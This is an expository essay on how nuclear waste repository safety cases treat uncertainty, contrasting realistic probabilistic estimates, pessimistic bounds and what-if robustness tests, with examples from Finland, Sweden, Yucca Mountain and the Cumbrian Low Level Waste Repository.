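# Pessimistic Bounds and Robustness Tests in Place of Prediction, in Nuclear Waste Disposal and AI Safety Cases

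## The problem of judging a repository over a million years

A geological repository is a set of tunnels or vaults, usually several hundred metres underground, in which a country permanently seals its most dangerous radioactive waste. Most of that waste is either spent fuel from nuclear power stations or glass containing what remains after reprocessing plants recover the useful material from the fuel. Once the waste is in place, the operator fills in the tunnels, seals the entrances and leaves. Safety then depends on the materials and the rock alone, with no guards, pumps or repairs, which engineers call passive safety. It is hard to show beforehand that this will work. Regulators want an argument that people living above the repository will receive only very small doses of radiation, and some want it to cover up to a million years, about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

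Finland is the first country to grant an operating licence for a spent fuel repository. Posiva, which built the repository at Olkiluoto on the west coast, announced the licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) puts the capacity at 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, with disposal running until the 2120s. Posiva has not yet buried any fuel, because STUK, the Finnish radiation regulator, must first inspect the finished plant. STUK had already spent more than four years on the application.

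### The barriers and the ways past them

The fuel at Olkiluoto will lie about 430 metres down, behind several barriers, which are the parts of the system that contain or delay the waste. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) lists them from the inside out. The first is a canister made of iron and copper. A buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and closes the gaps, surrounds each canister. More swelling clay fills the tunnels, plugs seal them, and the bedrock encloses everything. Posiva aims to store the fuel safely for at least 100,000 years, and for as many as a million.

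Barriers isolate and contain the waste. Isolation keeps people away from it, because it would irradiate anyone who stood near it unshielded. Containment keeps radioactive atoms, or radionuclides, from escaping and reaching people by other routes. Most of the calculations concern the route through water. Groundwater soaks through the clay buffer to the canister and corrodes the metal until a hole opens, which takes a very long time, or less if a weld was faulty. Water then enters and slowly dissolves the fuel. In the oxygen-poor water expected at such depths, this takes hundreds of thousands of years or more, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009). The dissolved radionuclides diffuse outwards through the buffer, and many kinds stick to the clay on the way. Those that get through enter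 cracks in the rock, or keep diffusing if the rock is itself a clay, and they decay throughout the journey. Any that remain may come up in a stream or a well, pass into crops and milk, and enter people's bodies. A few radionuclides, including chlorine-36 and iodine-129, are much more mobile than the rest, and disposal programmes expect them to travel fast by geological standards.

How much each barrier contributes depends on the rock. Clay and salt hardly let water flow, so programmes that dig in them rely on the rock from the start. Finland and Sweden have hard rock with fractures that can carry radionuclides away, so they rely on the canister. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the canister lifetimes that each programme expects. Carbon steel, which Belgium, Japan and Switzerland among others had chosen, should last between 500 and 100,000 years, and the copper canister of Finland and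 Sweden more than a million. The list also gives a lifetime of more than a thousand years for the copper canister, under pessimistic assumptions about initial defects and their consequences. The two figures describe the same canister, and the thousandfold gap between them comes from the analysts' choice of assumptions.

Besides being carried out by water, the waste could escape if somebody drills into the repository after the records are lost, or if uplift and erosion bring it towards the surface. Geologists avoid much of this risk by looking for sites where the land erodes slowly and there is nothing worth mining. Nobody can know what people will want from the ground in 50,000 years, so developers and regulators agree on a hypothetical drilling scenario and calculate its consequences.

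### Dose limits and distant times

Regulators usually limit the radiation dose that a repository may give people. They measure dose in sieverts, which put different kinds of radiation and exposures of different organs on a single scale of expected harm, mainly fatal cancers and hereditary disease. Natural sources give the average person two to three millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year. Limits for repositories are lower. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends that designers keep the dose to the public below 0.3 millisieverts a year or, where they combine doses with their probabilities, keep the risk below one in 100,000 a year.

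National dose limits differ most in how long they apply. The Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, ENSI (2020), requires that no future evolution of a repository cause an individual dose above 0.1 millisieverts a year. Swift (2016), in *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste*, counts Switzerland among the countries whose limits have no end date. Finland applies the same limit for at least several millennia, and after that allows effects equivalent to those of natural radioactive material in the earth's crust. For Yucca Mountain, a site in Nevada that the United States has since dropped, the limit was 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year from then until one million years.

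One reason for such horizons is that spent fuel never becomes harmless in itself. It loses much of its radioactivity early on, but some of its constituents decay extremely slowly (uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years). The other reason is ethical. People in the far future will not have used the electricity, and international guidance holds that they deserve at least the level of safety that is acceptable today.

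People disagree about how far that duty extends, and this disagreement shaped the Yucca Mountain limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency at first regulated only the first 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised it to regulate at the time of the highest dose, whenever that came, and a court rejected the 10,000-year cutoff because the agency had not justified departing from that advice. The agency wrote that it had "struggled to reconcile the competing claims of confidence in projections and intergenerational equity", and it eventually adopted the two-step limit.

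No experiment can check compliance with any of these limits. A corrosion test may run for ten or twenty years, and analysts must then extrapolate the results by a factor of thousands. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that good design makes this worse in one respect, because a repository that works delays every release, and analysts must then calculate doses for the distant future, which they know least about.

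Predictability declines at different rates in different parts of the system. The deep rock and the engineered barriers stay broadly predictable the longest, for a million years or so at well-chosen sites. Groundwater is harder to predict because climate alters its flow, and the land surface is harder still. Almost from the start, no one can forecast what people will eat or where they will dig wells. A few uncertainties shrink with time. The heat from fresh waste drives complicated processes in the clay and rock for some centuries or longer and then fades, which is one reason designers want canisters that outlast the hot period.

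Analysts therefore agree on a stand-in for future people at the surface, typically a small group who get all or most of their food and water locally. They compare the dose to this hypothetical group with the limit. Regulators and developers treat such figures as indicators for testing the repository rather than as forecasts of what a real person will receive.

### From validation to the safety case

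In the 1980s and 1990s many specialists hoped to validate their models, which meant showing that a model was true to the real system. *European Pilot Study on The Regulatory Review of the Safety Case* (Vigfusson, Maudoux and colleagues, 2007) recounts how they checked computer codes against one another, calibrated them on measurements and made blind predictions of experiments. Validation turned out to be impossible in principle, because a repository and its surroundings form an open system. Water, ice and people come in from outside, and nobody can map every crack without destroying the rock by drilling. A model that fits thirty years of borehole data may do so only because its errors cancel out, and a rival model may fit the same data equally well but diverge from it after ten thousand years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories*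 (1999), written by a group of specialists, accepted this, citing the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. It argued that a decision requires adequate confidence for the step at hand and a plan for the uncertainties that could still upset the finding of safety, rather than a complete description of the future. This looser standard, called "confidence building", replaced validation.

Repository developers use a safety case to support that confidence, and developers of AI models have since adopted the term. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) defines it as an organised set of evidence, analyses and arguments supporting the claim that the repository will be safe. It includes calculated doses, and may also include evidence that the rock has stayed undisturbed for tens of millions of years and comparisons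 with natural bodies of uranium ore. The developer always prepares a safety case for a particular decision, such as whether to start digging or whether to begin disposal, and revises it for the next one. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must give STUK an updated version within ten years of its licence.

The central calculation is the performance assessment, also called a safety assessment. Swift, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides it into four steps, which overlap and repeat in practice. Analysts first describe the waste, the site and the design. They then choose a small number of scenarios, each of which makes specific assumptions about uncertain things, such as when the next ice age will come. Next they model the separate processes, like corrosion and groundwater flow. Finally, they link these models into one of the whole system to calculate a radiation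 dose or a release of radioactive material. To avoid missing something, many programmes start from a long catalogue of features, events and processes and record a reason for every item they leave out. Under American rules, analysts may leave out anything with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening in a given year.

Nobody can prove that the catalogue is complete. Even if it is, each model needs numbers that nobody knows exactly, so the analyst has to choose them on some principle.

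### Best-estimate, conservative, pessimistic, bounding and what-if choices

Vigfusson and colleagues, from regulators and technical bodies in Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, describe the available principles. A hypothetical canister with a steel wall 50 millimetres thick can illustrate them all. In this example, laboratory tests in wet clay have given corrosion rates between 0.2 and 5 micrometres a year, with most results close to 1.

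A *best estimate* is the value or model that the analyst thinks most likely to reflect the real system, chosen without regard to the resulting dose. Here it is 1 micrometre a year, at which rate the wall lasts 50,000 years. An analyst who raises the rate to 2 micrometres to be safe is no longer making a best estimate, even if the change is sensible.

A *conservative* choice is less likely to be right but still conceivable, and the analyst makes it because it raises the calculated harm. In practice, the analyst takes a value from the unfavourable end of the range found in studies and measurements. For the canister that is 5 micrometres a year, which reduces the calculated lifetime to 10,000 years. This figure still comes from tests, so its reliability depends on how well they covered the conditions underground.

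A *pessimistic* choice, which the group also calls penalising, is a value worse than anything that could occur, rather than one taken from the measurements. The analyst may derive it from a physical limit. Deep underground, where oxygen is scarce, steel corrodes by reacting with water, so it cannot corrode faster than water arrives. Suppose the most water that could conceivably come through the clay, all reacting immediately, would corrode 25 micrometres of steel a year. The wall would then last 2,000 years. Nobody expects a real canister to corrode that fast, but the analyst can claim that none would fail sooner, provided that the physics of the limit is right and the steel cannot fail in any other way.

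"Bounding" and "what-if" describe whole calculations. In a *bounding case*, the analyst models an extreme but realistic situation (the group mentions an extreme ice age and a major earthquake) and intends the result to be at least as bad as any realistic outcome. For the invented repository, that could mean a severe glaciation that drives more water through the rock, with every canister corroding at 25 micrometres a year. If the dose to the imaginary farmers stays under the limit, the developer can argue that it would do so in every realistic future, and the decision no longer depends on the true corrosion rate.

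In a *what-if case*, the analyst assumes something that the scientific evidence does not support, to see whether the system would still be safe. The group's example is a barrier that fails for no defined reason. An analyst could assume, for instance, that all the canisters vanish on the day the repository closes, which no measured or theoretical corrosion rate would produce. The calculation then shows how well the clay and the rock would perform without the canisters. A low dose means that safety does not depend on the canisters. A high dose would not by itself count as a breach of the limit, since nobody suggests that the event will happen, but it would show the designers how much the repository relies on the steel.

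Bounding and what-if cases are easy to confuse because both look harsh, the what-if case often more so. In a bounding case, the analyst claims that reality lies within the bound. If someone finds a process that corrodes steel at 40 micrometres a year, that claim is false and the argument for compliance must be revised. The discovery does not affect the what-if case, because there the analyst made no claim about how steel behaves.

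A what-if case cannot serve as a pessimistic bound, because it can be extreme in one respect and still leave out a real danger. For example, a calculation that assumes the canisters vanish leaves out the gas that real steel gives off as it corrodes. The pressure from that gas can damage the neighbouring barriers, a hazard that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tells designers to consider.

### Three ways to argue for safety

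Specialists disagree about which of these calculations should count most. Some argue that analysts should estimate realistically and state their uncertainty, so that decision-makers can see what is likely to happen and how sure anyone is of it. Others favor pessimistic bounds, because a regulator needs to know only that the dose will stay under the limit, and a sufficiently pessimistic calculation can show that without a forecast. Still others argue that analysts should test robustness by deliberately removing or weakening barriers and checking whether the finding of safety still holds.

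Real programmes mix all three. Nagra, the Swiss disposal organisation, put realistic, pessimistic and what-if calculations side by side in its 2002 safety case. Programmes also mix approaches within a single calculation. The 1996 assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository in salt for waste from weapons production, took the realistic approach. Analysts ran the models many times with values sampled from ranges to get a spread of possible outcomes. But they also assumed, as Swift describes, that radionuclides would pass through certain thin layers in the salt without sticking to anything. Even on that pessimistic assumption, the layers were not a significant route out, so the project did not need the experiments that a realistic value would have required.

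Vigfusson and colleagues report a common rule of thumb for such mixtures. Analysts use the model with the best scientific support where uncertainty is low, and a conservative or pessimistic one where it is high. In both cases they prefer simple models, so long as these do not understate the harm. As the project advances, research lets them replace some of the pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones, though the group doubts that anyone will ever replace them all, and thinks it often wrong for a regulator to insist on either approach throughout. Experts decide case by case, partly by judgement, whether the uncertainty about a given corrosion rate counts as low or high.

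## The case for realistic estimates with stated uncertainty

People who favour realistic estimates want analysts to base their calculations on what the evidence makes likely, and to carry the uncertainty through to a range of doses with probabilities attached. A regulator can then see roughly how large the dose will be and how wrong that figure might be. In *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Underground Radioactive Waste Disposal Facility*, Thompson analysed a hypothetical repository in clay 150 metres below Harwell in England. Thompson found that upper bounds on the risk were unlikely to be useful and that relying on single best estimates was hard to justify, and concluded that a full probabilistic analysis was needed.

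### How a probabilistic performance assessment works

The invented steel canister used earlier has a 50-millimetre wall and measured corrosion rates of 0.2 to 5 micrometres a year. The analyst now uses a probability distribution, a curve giving the likelihood of each rate, instead of choosing one rate. Most of the probability would lie near 1 micrometre a year and very little at either end. Every other uncertain quantity, such as the speed of the groundwater or how strongly each radionuclide sticks to the clay, gets its own distribution.

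Some distributions come directly from measurements. Where measurements are few, experts supply the distributions. Steve Hora of the University of Hawaii described the usual procedure at a Stockholm workshop, whose papers make up the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004). A controversial question needs at least three experts, and experts beyond the first ten or twelve add little. They receive training first, because experts tend to understate their uncertainty. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the American repository in salt, used this procedure for only six to eight questions.

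A computer then draws one value at random from each distribution. The American rules for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which CustomsMobile's *Results of compliance assessments* reproduces, require draws from across the entire range, so a developer cannot leave out inconvenient extremes. One draw might combine a corrosion rate of 0.8 micrometres a year with slow groundwater, and the wall would last 62,500 years. The next might combine 4 micrometres a year with fast groundwater and clay that holds radionuclides poorly, and the wall would last 12,500 years. If two quantities rise and fall together in nature, the computer has to draw them together, or it will produce combinations that could not exist.

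The analyst feeds each set of values into the model of the whole repository and gets one curve of dose against time. Hundreds or thousands of repetitions (a Monte Carlo calculation) give as many curves, each of them one way the future might go. To condense them, the analyst averages across all the runs at each date. With N runs, and D₁(t) standing for the dose in the first run at time t,

mean dose at time t = (D₁(t) + D₂(t) + … + D_N(t)) / N

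The peak of this mean curve is the figure regulators most often compare with a dose limit. Swedish rules limit risk instead, so SKB, the Swedish disposal company, multiplies the mean dose by an assumed 0.073 chance of serious harm per sievert. The Swedish limit of one in a million a year corresponds to a dose of about 14 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year.

The average gives weight to unlikely bad outcomes. Suppose that in year 20,000, 90 of 100 runs have intact canisters and no dose, nine give 0.01 millisieverts and one gives 1 millisievert. An estimate based only on the most likely case would be zero, but the mean is 0.0109 millisieverts, more than nine-tenths of which comes from the worst run.

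Nuclear Waste Services encountered this effect at Britain's Low Level Waste Repository, a site on the Cumbrian coast where trenches and vaults near the surface hold much less dangerous waste than a deep repository would. The company submitted a new safety case to the Environment Agency on 1 May 2026, the first major one in 15 years (PoliticsHome, 2026). Nuclear Waste Services' *2026 Environmental Safety Case for the LLWR* (2026) estimates the risk to somebody who uses a future well between the site and the sea. With a best estimate for every input, the risk peaks at 2.3 in a billion a year, and iodine-129 and technetium-99 are the main contributors. When the analysts sampled the inputs, the mean risk peaked at 4.2 in ten million, about 180 times higher, and thorium-232 and its decay products contributed the largest share. Most of that mean came from a handful of runs in which radium or thorium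 stuck poorly to the surrounding material. Both figures are below the regulator's guidance level of one in a million, but with only the best-estimate run, the company would have underestimated the risk and misjudged which radionuclides to worry about.

Analysts can also use the same set of runs to find which inputs matter. Analysts working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would have licensed the Yucca Mountain repository, varied the inputs of their own model of the site and sorted its parts by importance. They rated two things as highly significant: the thin oxide film that protects the waste packages from corrosion, and the capacity of the sediments to hold back neptunium-237. Defective welds mattered little because they would affect only a small fraction of the packages. The analysts proposed that reviewers question the developer closely about the film and give the welds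 a simplified review based on bounding assumptions.

### "Reasonable expectation" at Yucca Mountain

The United States wrote a preference for this approach into law. Its standard for Yucca Mountain, still in the federal regulations, requires the Department of Energy to show a "reasonable expectation" that doses will stay within the limits. The eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal* explains that this requires less than absolute proof, since nobody can prove how a repository will perform over such long periods, and that it allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. Analysts may not leave out an important quantity just because it is hard to estimate precisely, and they must focus on the "full range of defensible and reasonable parameter distributions" rather than only on extreme situations and values.

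The word "only" in that last point means that extreme values stay in the calculation, at the ends of the distributions, with whatever probability the evidence supports. The rule excludes a safety case that relies on extremes alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then judges compliance by the arithmetic mean of the projected doses over a million years.

The rule mixes realistic assumptions with severe ones. It assumes that the person at risk lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater, which is a severe assumption about where people will settle, and drinks two litres of that water a day. But it also assumes that the person eats the average diet in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley today. Analysts may not speculate about changes in society or technology, and they must make "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions about geology, groundwater and climate. The government therefore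 chose the answers to questions that no evidence could settle, and asked for probabilities on most of the others.

Abe Van Luik of the Department of Energy told the Stockholm workshop how hard this was to carry out. Reviewers of an earlier Yucca Mountain assessment had complained that its scientific disciplines treated uncertainty inconsistently. The department responded with a common strategy that aimed at realism but still allowed simple models and conservative choices if analysts justified and explained them. When two models of a process gave significantly different results for the whole system, analysts could run both with weights or choose the more conservative one.

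### What pessimism costs

Much of the argument for realistic estimates consists of objections to pessimistic ones. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, deals mostly with possible accidents at working plants. The operators accept that some of these analyses need to be cautious, but they worry that cautious assumptions compound. To estimate a worker's dose from an airborne release, an analyst multiplies factors such as the amount of radioactive material, the fraction that escapes and the fraction that gets through the filters. If each of three factors is ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

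To see how extreme that is, suppose that the three factors vary independently, that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that each cautious value has a 5% chance of being too low. The real dose then has a 5% chance of exceeding 54 times the central estimate, and about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding 1,000 times that estimate. The analyst intended a 5% chance of underestimating the dose but ended up with about 0.2%.

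Analysts also lose track of how cautious they have been. One British operator routinely calculated a worst-case dose and a best-estimate dose for each accident, and the two differed by a factor of about 200. On review, the "best estimate" contained so many cautious assumptions that it was conservative enough by itself.

The guide includes cases where this cost money or created a new danger. At one plant, the staff overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was there. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the system or to harm anyone. At another plant, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid enough cooling for the hottest liquid they could expect. The tank ran too cold, so the operators shut down two of its four cooling coils. Years later, safety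 reviewers noticed that radioactive liquid could leak into an idle coil and flow outside the shielding when someone restarted it. No one received an unusual dose, but the hazard existed only because the designers had planned for the hottest liquid without considering that the tank might run too cold.

The mistakes at these plants came to light because the plants were in use. In a repository, nobody will ever find out if a canister has twice as much copper as it needs, and the money spent on the extra copper will not be available for a better plug or a longer survey of the rock. To spend sensibly, the designers would need to know how the system is likely to behave. Allan Hedin of SKB argued at Stockholm that pessimistic assumptions might be enough to show compliance, but that the assessment must also guide the design, the research programme and the site investigations, which need a fuller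 account of each uncertainty.

Pessimistic assumptions can also misdirect research. If an analyst treats corrosion pessimistically and groundwater realistically, corrosion will dominate the calculated dose, whether or not it would dominate the actual dose. The programme may then spend ten years on corrosion tests and fail to examine a real weakness in the rock. The Safety Case Forum cites a warning that a very conservative method may mask important safety issues.

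The same unevenness distorts comparisons between sites. Suppose site A would actually give a dose of 0.001 millisieverts a year and site B 0.004. Site A is less well explored, so its analysts build in a factor of 50 for caution and report 0.05. The analysts at B need only a factor of five and report 0.02. Anyone who chooses by the reported doses will pick B, the site with the higher actual dose. Rodolfo Avila, a Swedish consultant, told the workshop that nobody can rationally weigh the risk against other interests without knowing how much caution a figure contains.

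At worst, a pessimistic assessment could lead authorities to reject a good design. Vigfusson and colleagues warn that this could happen if a pessimistic calculation misleadingly comes out above the limit, though they do not name a repository where it has. Nuclear Waste Services ran into a milder version of the problem in 2026, when it considered adding some intermediate-level waste to the Cumbrian site. The calculated dose to the most exposed neighbours peaked at 0.35 millisieverts a year, above the constraint of 0.3 and up from 0.14 with low-level waste alone. Nearly all of the dose was direct radiation from the open vaults. The company notes that its model for direct radiation is cautious, so the real dose could be above the constraint or comfortably below it. It intends to improve the model before anyone decides to accept the extra waste.

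### Invented probabilities and buried judgements

Realistic calculations need probabilities, and for many questions about a repository there is nothing to base them on. Vigfusson and colleagues report that past attempts to put every scenario into a single probabilistic model proved unsatisfactory, including "total system performance assessments" like the one for Yucca Mountain. Analysts had to assign a probability to every feature, event and process, often arbitrarily. The result can look like a measurement of risk even though it depends partly on made-up numbers. Andra, the French disposal agency, decided to refer to probabilities as little as possible in its 2005 safety case, partly because it is hard to say how likely somebody is to drill a borehole into the site within a million years.

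Even where there is a record, people may explain it away. The British operators describe an analyst who learned that a building had had two fires in ten years. The analyst argued that fires would not happen again because the plant had taken steps to prevent them, and put the frequency at one in 10,000 a year, 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate. Nothing in the method prevents this, and a developer who wants a licence has a motive to do it. An analyst bound to pessimistic values has less room to act on that motive.

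Experts often fix on a narrow range around their first guess, so facilitators press them to consider higher and lower values, and the analyst may then widen the range further to be safe. Hora told the workshop that experts can differ from one another by more than the uncertainty any one of them admits to. The mean risk for the Cumbrian well depends on a few runs with unusually weak sorption. The chance of such runs depends on the tails of distributions that came partly from experts, so slightly shorter or longer tails could have changed the mean risk a great deal.

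Rare events cause a further problem because the model runs may miss them. If an event has one chance in 10,000 of happening during the whole period, a calculation with 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including it. The analysts can run the model far more often, which may take too much computing time, or treat the event separately, which means the assessment is no longer one complete calculation. If somebody discovers a new process late in the project, the analysts have to repeat the whole assessment.

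Reducing thousands of runs to one number also loses information. A small dose that people will almost certainly receive can produce the same risk as a large dose that they probably will not. French safety guidance avoids using risk as a measure on the grounds that it implies a "debatable equivalence" between lowering the probability and lowering the exposure. Advisers to the German environment ministry made a similar objection when specialists proposed new criteria there. They thought it wrong to let a low probability compensate for a severe consequence, and regarded any potential dose above 1 millisievert a year as a problem, however unlikely it was.

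Arnaud Grévoz of Andra, an agency that avoids probabilities, gave supporters of probabilities a good answer to the charge that the numbers are invented. He acknowledged at Stockholm that an analyst who works with fixed scenarios must still judge how probable they are in order to decide which ones deserve attention. On that view, no purely deterministic approach exists. An analyst who takes 5 micrometres a year as a conservative corrosion rate has judged 8 too unlikely to consider. Stating that judgement as a probability at least lets others dispute it. This argument is strongest for things like corrosion, where evidence exists and people disagree about how to interpret it, and much weaker for the borehole, where an expert's probability may be no better than a guess.

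### When more ignorance looks like less risk

One objection to using the average is that admitting to more uncertainty can lower it. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, in the early 1980s, it emerged that the developer had apparently lowered its estimate of the risk by admitting to more uncertainty about when certain events would happen. This effect became known as risk dilution. In a paper written for the Swedish regulators and the Stockholm workshop, the British consultants Roger Wilmot and Peter Robinson define it as any situation in which greater uncertainty about the inputs leads to a lower calculated risk.

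A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose that a fault will certainly shift at some point in the next 100,000 years and release a pulse of radionuclides, which will give the people above 2 millisieverts a year for 1,000 years. Every date is equally likely. Each run of the calculation puts the pulse in a different place, so at any given date it is under way in only about one run in 100. The mean dose is therefore

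2 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.02 millisieverts a year

which is a fifth of a limit of 0.1. Yet in every one of the runs, people receive twenty times the limit for a thousand years.

Now suppose that geologists study the fault and narrow the date to a particular period of 10,000 years. The mean dose within that period rises to 0.2 millisieverts and the repository fails. If they instead become less certain and spread the date over a million years, the mean dose falls to 0.002 millisieverts and the repository passes. The developer gets the worst result by doing the research, although the rock and the waste are the same in all three calculations.

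Uncertainty about place can have the same effect. Sweden has a separate repository, called SFR, for waste from running its power stations, and people could receive a dose from it through a well drilled into the contaminated groundwater. The contaminated area covers about 0.2 square kilometres and the region has about 0.5 wells per square kilometre, so the area contains 0.1 wells on average, and SKB multiplied the dose by 0.1. But over a long period there will be a well in the contaminated water about 10% of the time, and its users will then receive the full dose. The Yucca Mountain rule prevents this reduction by placing its imaginary resident above the worst of the contamination, whereas the British well calculation includes a probability that the well exists.

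Defenders of the mean say that it gives the correct answer for an individual. On present knowledge, somebody who will live 40,000 years from now has one chance in 100 of living during the pulse, and so an expected dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. Averaging the peak doses from each run would instead treat that person as if they lived through the worst millennium of every possible future. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose the mean curve for this reason. The argument is sound if the limit is meant to hold down each person's risk, but it fails if a country has promised that no generation will receive more than the limit, because in this example one generation certainly will. The Swiss rule is such a promise. It forbids any future evolution of the repository from causing a dose above 0.1 millisieverts, so the fault would violate it whatever the mean dose.

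In practice, the size of the effect depends on how sharp the pulse is. Wilmot and Robinson measured it as the average of the peaks divided by the peak of the average, a ratio that is 100 in the fault example. They calculated it for a Swedish repository with one faulty canister, whose pinhole suddenly widens at an unknown time between 1,000 and 100,000 years. Over 100 runs the ratio was only 1.55, because the clay and the rock spread each release over such a long time that the curves from different runs largely overlapped. When they switched off two of the spreading processes, the ratio rose to 3.47. They concluded that dilution is unlikely to matter when an event damages only one barrier of several. They tested only one type of repository, with a distribution of dates they had made up for the purpose, so their result does not show that dilution is small in other designs. International reviewers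 had seen a potential for dilution at Yucca Mountain, but neither they nor the developer worked out how much difference it made.

### Separate results and mixed methods

Most of these objections are weaker if the developer publishes more than the average. Wilmot and Robinson recommend that regulators ask for the results of all the runs and for the dilution ratio, and require the developer to justify its approach if the ratio is above about 10. Where the date of an event is the main uncertainty, the regulator can also ask for calculations with the event at several fixed dates. In the fault example, each of these calculations would show the full 2 millisieverts.

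The same remedy helps with buried judgements. For its Swedish repository, SKB planned to divide the future into about ten scenarios, describe how the repository would change in each, and calculate doses only where the canisters failed. It would then multiply each scenario's mean dose by that scenario's probability and add up the results. A reader who distrusts one scenario's probability can apply a different one to its dose. Hedin expected SKB to deliberately set several of the probabilities pessimistically, so that the total would somewhat overstate the risk.

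Vigfusson and colleagues recommend a mixture of this kind, with a limited number of scenarios. Some would be calculated with fixed values and others with probabilities for part of the uncertainty, and the differences between the scenarios would cover the rest. Probabilistic runs can pick up dangerous combinations that nobody would have thought to choose, while fixed cases are easier to follow and to explain to the public. The group also warns that a great many fixed scenarios would be as hard to understand as one giant model.

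The British operators describe a shortcut for limiting caution when there is too little information for a full analysis. The analyst uses mean values for nearly all the inputs and bounding values for one or two, which should give a result near the true 95th percentile. In the earlier example with three factors, one cautious value and two means give 71 times the central estimate, compared with 54 times at the true 95th percentile and 1,000 times with three cautious values.

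When an assessment mixes realistic and cautious assumptions, readers may no longer know which parts of the result are realistic. Nuclear Waste Services addressed this in 2026 by stating a rule and auditing its own work against it. *Assessment of Long term Radiological Impacts*, one of its supporting reports, explains that the analysts represent the site as realistically as they can, and make cautious assumptions where they cannot robustly quantify realistic ones. The Environment Agency does not ask for extra caution, because it has already set the guidance level very low. Each route by which radionuclides could reach people has a reference case with best-estimate models and values, and variants that change them. The analysts used full probabilistic calculations only where they understood the uncertainty in the inputs well enough. They treat any assumption likely to misrepresent the site as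 a bias, even if it is cautious, and record those that need more work in a register.

In practice, the analysts made realistic estimates where they knew enough to do so and cautious assumptions elsewhere. They used best estimates for rates of corrosion and water flow, but they assumed habits that would expose people more than most, and left those habits out of the uncertainty analysis. Calculations for when the sea erodes the site assume that no waste has leaked out earlier, so all of it is still there except what has decayed. Because nobody could say how likely each course of erosion is, the company gives those results mainly as doses, without probabilities. The highest of its central figures is 22 microsieverts a year, for somebody who uses the beach for recreation. The company judges this consistent with the guidance level, which corresponds to a dose of 20 microsieverts a year.

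At this site, a realistic expectation has also turned out too favourable. An interim cap over the old trenches was supposed to keep rain out, but monitoring showed that it was performing worse than expected from its design. Workers opened it up and found damage to the plastic membrane, probably from its construction, and the company is now replacing most of it. The reference case for the distant future depends on a final cap, not yet complete, keeping the waste largely dry for hundreds of years. Nuclear Waste Services therefore had good reason to include a variant in which that cap lets in much more water than expected and starts to degrade much sooner. In that variant, the risk to the well user was about a hundred times higher but still well below the guidance level.

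## The case for pessimistic bounds

Anyone who had counted on the interim cap over the Cumbrian trenches had to think again when workers found it damaged. An analyst who had given the cap no credit would have had nothing to correct. People who favour pessimistic bounds want to argue for repositories in this way wherever they can. A regulator deciding on a licence needs to know whether the dose will stay under the limit, and can decide without knowing how far under. With a limit of 0.1 millisieverts a year, doses of 0.00005 and 0.005 lead to the same decision. The analyst therefore looks for a figure that the true dose cannot exceed. If that figure is below the limit, then

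true dose ≤ upper bound < dose limit

and the repository complies, whatever the true dose turns out to be.

Setting a pessimistic bound takes less knowledge than making a forecast. For the hypothetical steel canister, the analyst doesn't need to know the true corrosion rate, only the maximum amount of water that could reach the steel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts this reasoning in its technical document 975. A calculated dose may be so far below the standard that there is little doubt it complies, even if the calculation is very uncertain. The agency considers an assessment robust if it meets the requirements while being "manifestly conservative". It thinks this is perhaps the simplest way to make an assessment robust, though it may not always be possible.

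### "Sufficient validation"

The argument grew out of attempts to validate repository models. In May 1990, specialists met in Stockholm for a symposium on validating models of how water and radionuclides move through rock. The proceedings, the OECD's *Safety assessment of radioactive waste repositories* (1991), include "Sufficient Validation: The Value of Robustness in Performance Assessment and System Design" by McCombie, McKinley and Zuidema. The title links the validation of models to the robustness of the design, which engineers might treat separately. If the design leaves a large safety margin, even a crude model can be good enough to show that the repository complies.

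In a later paper from Nagra and the University of Berne, *An Approach to Validation of Solubility Databases for Performance Assessment* (1998), McKinley, Alexander and colleagues applied the idea to solubility data. They noted that Switzerland specifically required validation, which they took to mean showing that data are appropriate for their intended use. They argued that showing the data are conservative is generally sufficient, so validation may be undemanding in some cases. They cited the 1990 paper for their definition of a robust system, one that depends on well-understood processes and is largely insensitive to uncertainties and outside disturbances.

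American specialists reached similar positions. *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* describes Sandia National Laboratories' strategy of showing that models represented the real system well enough for the regulations, without trying to prove them absolutely correct. A paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) likewise advises that a model's intended use should determine how much validation it needs. Zuidema later joined Devillers, Allan and colleagues (1999) in writing the Nuclear Energy Agency report that replaced validation with confidence building.

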